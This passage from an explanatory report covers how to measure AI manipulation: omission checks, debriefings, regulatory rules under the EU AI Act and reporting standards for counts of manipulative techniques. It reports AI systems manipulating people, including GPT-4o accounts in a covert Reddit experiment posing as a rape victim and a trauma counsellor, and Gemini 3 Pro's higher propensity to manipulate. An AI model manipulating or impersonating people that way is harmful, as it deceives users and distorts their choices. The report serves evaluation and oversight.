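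To check for omissions, the evaluator has to list the facts that matter before reading any replies. For the fund, these might be the withdrawal fee, the risk of loss and a cheaper alternative. The evaluator then records, for each conversation, which facts the customer learned before deciding and which ones the chatbot got wrong. Checking whole conversations avoids penalising a reply for leaving out something the chatbot explained earlier.

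The list reflects a judgment about which facts matter. The evaluator can test that judgment by showing the missing fact to some randomly chosen customers and seeing whether their decisions change. This test is easier to run for investment funds than for public policy.

Another test is whether people still accept the influence after learning about it. Studies in which a model has a secret goal usually end with a debriefing. Researchers could use it to tell participants what the chatbot was trying to achieve and what it left out, then let them revise their choice. Many would revise it if the influence depended on concealment.

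People may also revise a choice only because a researcher tells them that someone tried to influence them, or keep a bad choice to avoid looking foolish. A control group helps with the first problem. If 30 per cent of people revise their choice after a conversation with the selling chatbot, and 10 per cent do so after a neutral one followed by a similar debriefing, the difference of 20 percentage points is better evidence than the 30 per cent alone. The test still fails for someone who is grateful for having been manipulated, as the fitness coach's client might be.

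### What studies with people can and cannot support

Randomised studies have limits too, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Random assignment supports the claim that the AI caused the difference in the study, but not the claim that the AI would have the same effect on other people, in other tasks or after the developer updates the model.

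Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that current AI is probably less persuasive than a typical professional outside the lab, even though it beats professionals in experiments. The experiments are contrived, and even the one with real donations involved less than a pound per person. Linch gives more weight to the apparently modest effects of AI persuasion so far, based on judgment rather than measurement.

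Laboratory studies can also underestimate how persuasive a model can be, because researchers can't ethically let it do everything a dishonest user would. In a heavily criticized covert experiment, researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. According to Linch, its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, while OpenAI's test, in which contractors rated written arguments, had put the model at about the 78th. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show how much laboratory studies underestimate AI. The accounts also posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and an annotator looking for techniques in those posts would have had no way to know that these people did not exist.

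### What regulators and developers use

The ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act depends on a system's aim or effect and the likely harm, as well as its technique. According to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, an AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely.

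Under the Commission's guidelines, a system can use such techniques without falling under the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that the guidelines consider unlikely to cause significant harm, including one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The guidelines are not binding, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

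The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement rules. The Commission considers that the ban already covers the most harmful dark patterns and may cover the most harmful self-help chatbots. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under it, so companies could not learn from decided cases what evidence of harm is enough.

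The EU's code of practice, which calls for companies to assess harmful manipulation before release, is voluntary. Its drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the rules for the most advanced models. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies run lighter checks, such as automated evaluations, at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release. They also have to define in advance which risks they will accept.

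A technique count would suit the lighter checks. If the rate of appeals to guilt doubled between two versions of a model, the company would have good reason to investigate. The full assessment also needs scenarios of who might be harmed and how, which companies are still working out. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of the code's signatories has discussed how to identify these scenarios.

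Google DeepMind has its own threshold, which King describes as exploratory. A model reaches the company's "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Because this threshold concerns what a model can do to people, efficacy is more relevant to it than the rate of manipulative cues.

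According to Kowal and colleagues' summary of Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model had a higher propensity to manipulate than earlier models, but Google found no evidence that this made it more effective. On one measure of belief change, the odds were more than double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margin of error was too wide for the difference to be significant. Kowal and colleagues think the model probably was more persuasive and that the study was too small to establish it.

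A small study can rule out very little. Suppose 5 of 50 people change sides after talking to an old model and 9 of 50 after talking to a new one. The odds have nearly doubled, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 6.4, so the new model could be less persuasive or several times more so. The researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 18 per cent. A company that reports "no evidence" of greater efficacy should also say how large an effect its study could have missed.

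### How to report a technique count

Poor reporting is common across AI evaluation. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and about half offered any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of papers that two of them coded.

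Their recommendations and the other work on validity suggest six rules for technique counts:

1. Publish the list, with its definitions, examples and known gaps. *Measuring what Matters* recommends measuring the parts of a composite concept separately, so the report should give a figure for each technique as well as any total. It should also disclose whether the developer trained the model on a similar list.
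2. Give the agreement between people for each technique, from before they discussed their labels, and describe who they were.
3. Give the detector's error rates on replies from the model being tested, not on news articles or another company's model.
4. State what the rate is a rate of. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The population includes the prompts, the model's settings and the treatment of refusals.
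5. Give a margin of error that allows for related replies. If 1,000 replies come from 200 conversations, and replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, they contain about as much information as 455 independent ones.
6. Report any evidence that links the count to what people believed, did or lost, and say so plainly if there is none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also asks evaluators to state which decision a score is meant to inform.

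The third rule can change a result considerably. Suppose the bank takes one reply from each of 1,000 conversations, and its detector flags 120 of them for appeals to guilt. The raw rate is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10 to 14. People then read 100 of the flagged replies and find a real appeal to guilt in 60. They also read 200 of the unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find 4 that the detector missed. The corrected rate is:

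> 0.12 × 0.60 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

The new interval runs from about 7 to 11 per cent. The better estimate lies outside the old interval, which allowed for chance in which replies were chosen but not for the detector's mistakes. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 4 missed replies, so reading more of the unflagged replies would narrow the interval most.

The bank's published result might then look like this:

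> An estimated 9 per cent of replies appealed to guilt (95 per cent interval: 7 to 11), based on one randomly chosen reply from each of 1,000 test conversations about savings, including refusals. Two people separately labelled 300 of the replies, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.61. The bank has not tested whether these appeals affect what customers buy. The count does not cover false statements or undisclosed fees.

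To see which prompts produced the appeals, a reader would need the replies and labels themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing such data should be required. With it, a critic of the bank could apply a different list to the same replies, or check whether the replies that the detector passed left out the fee.
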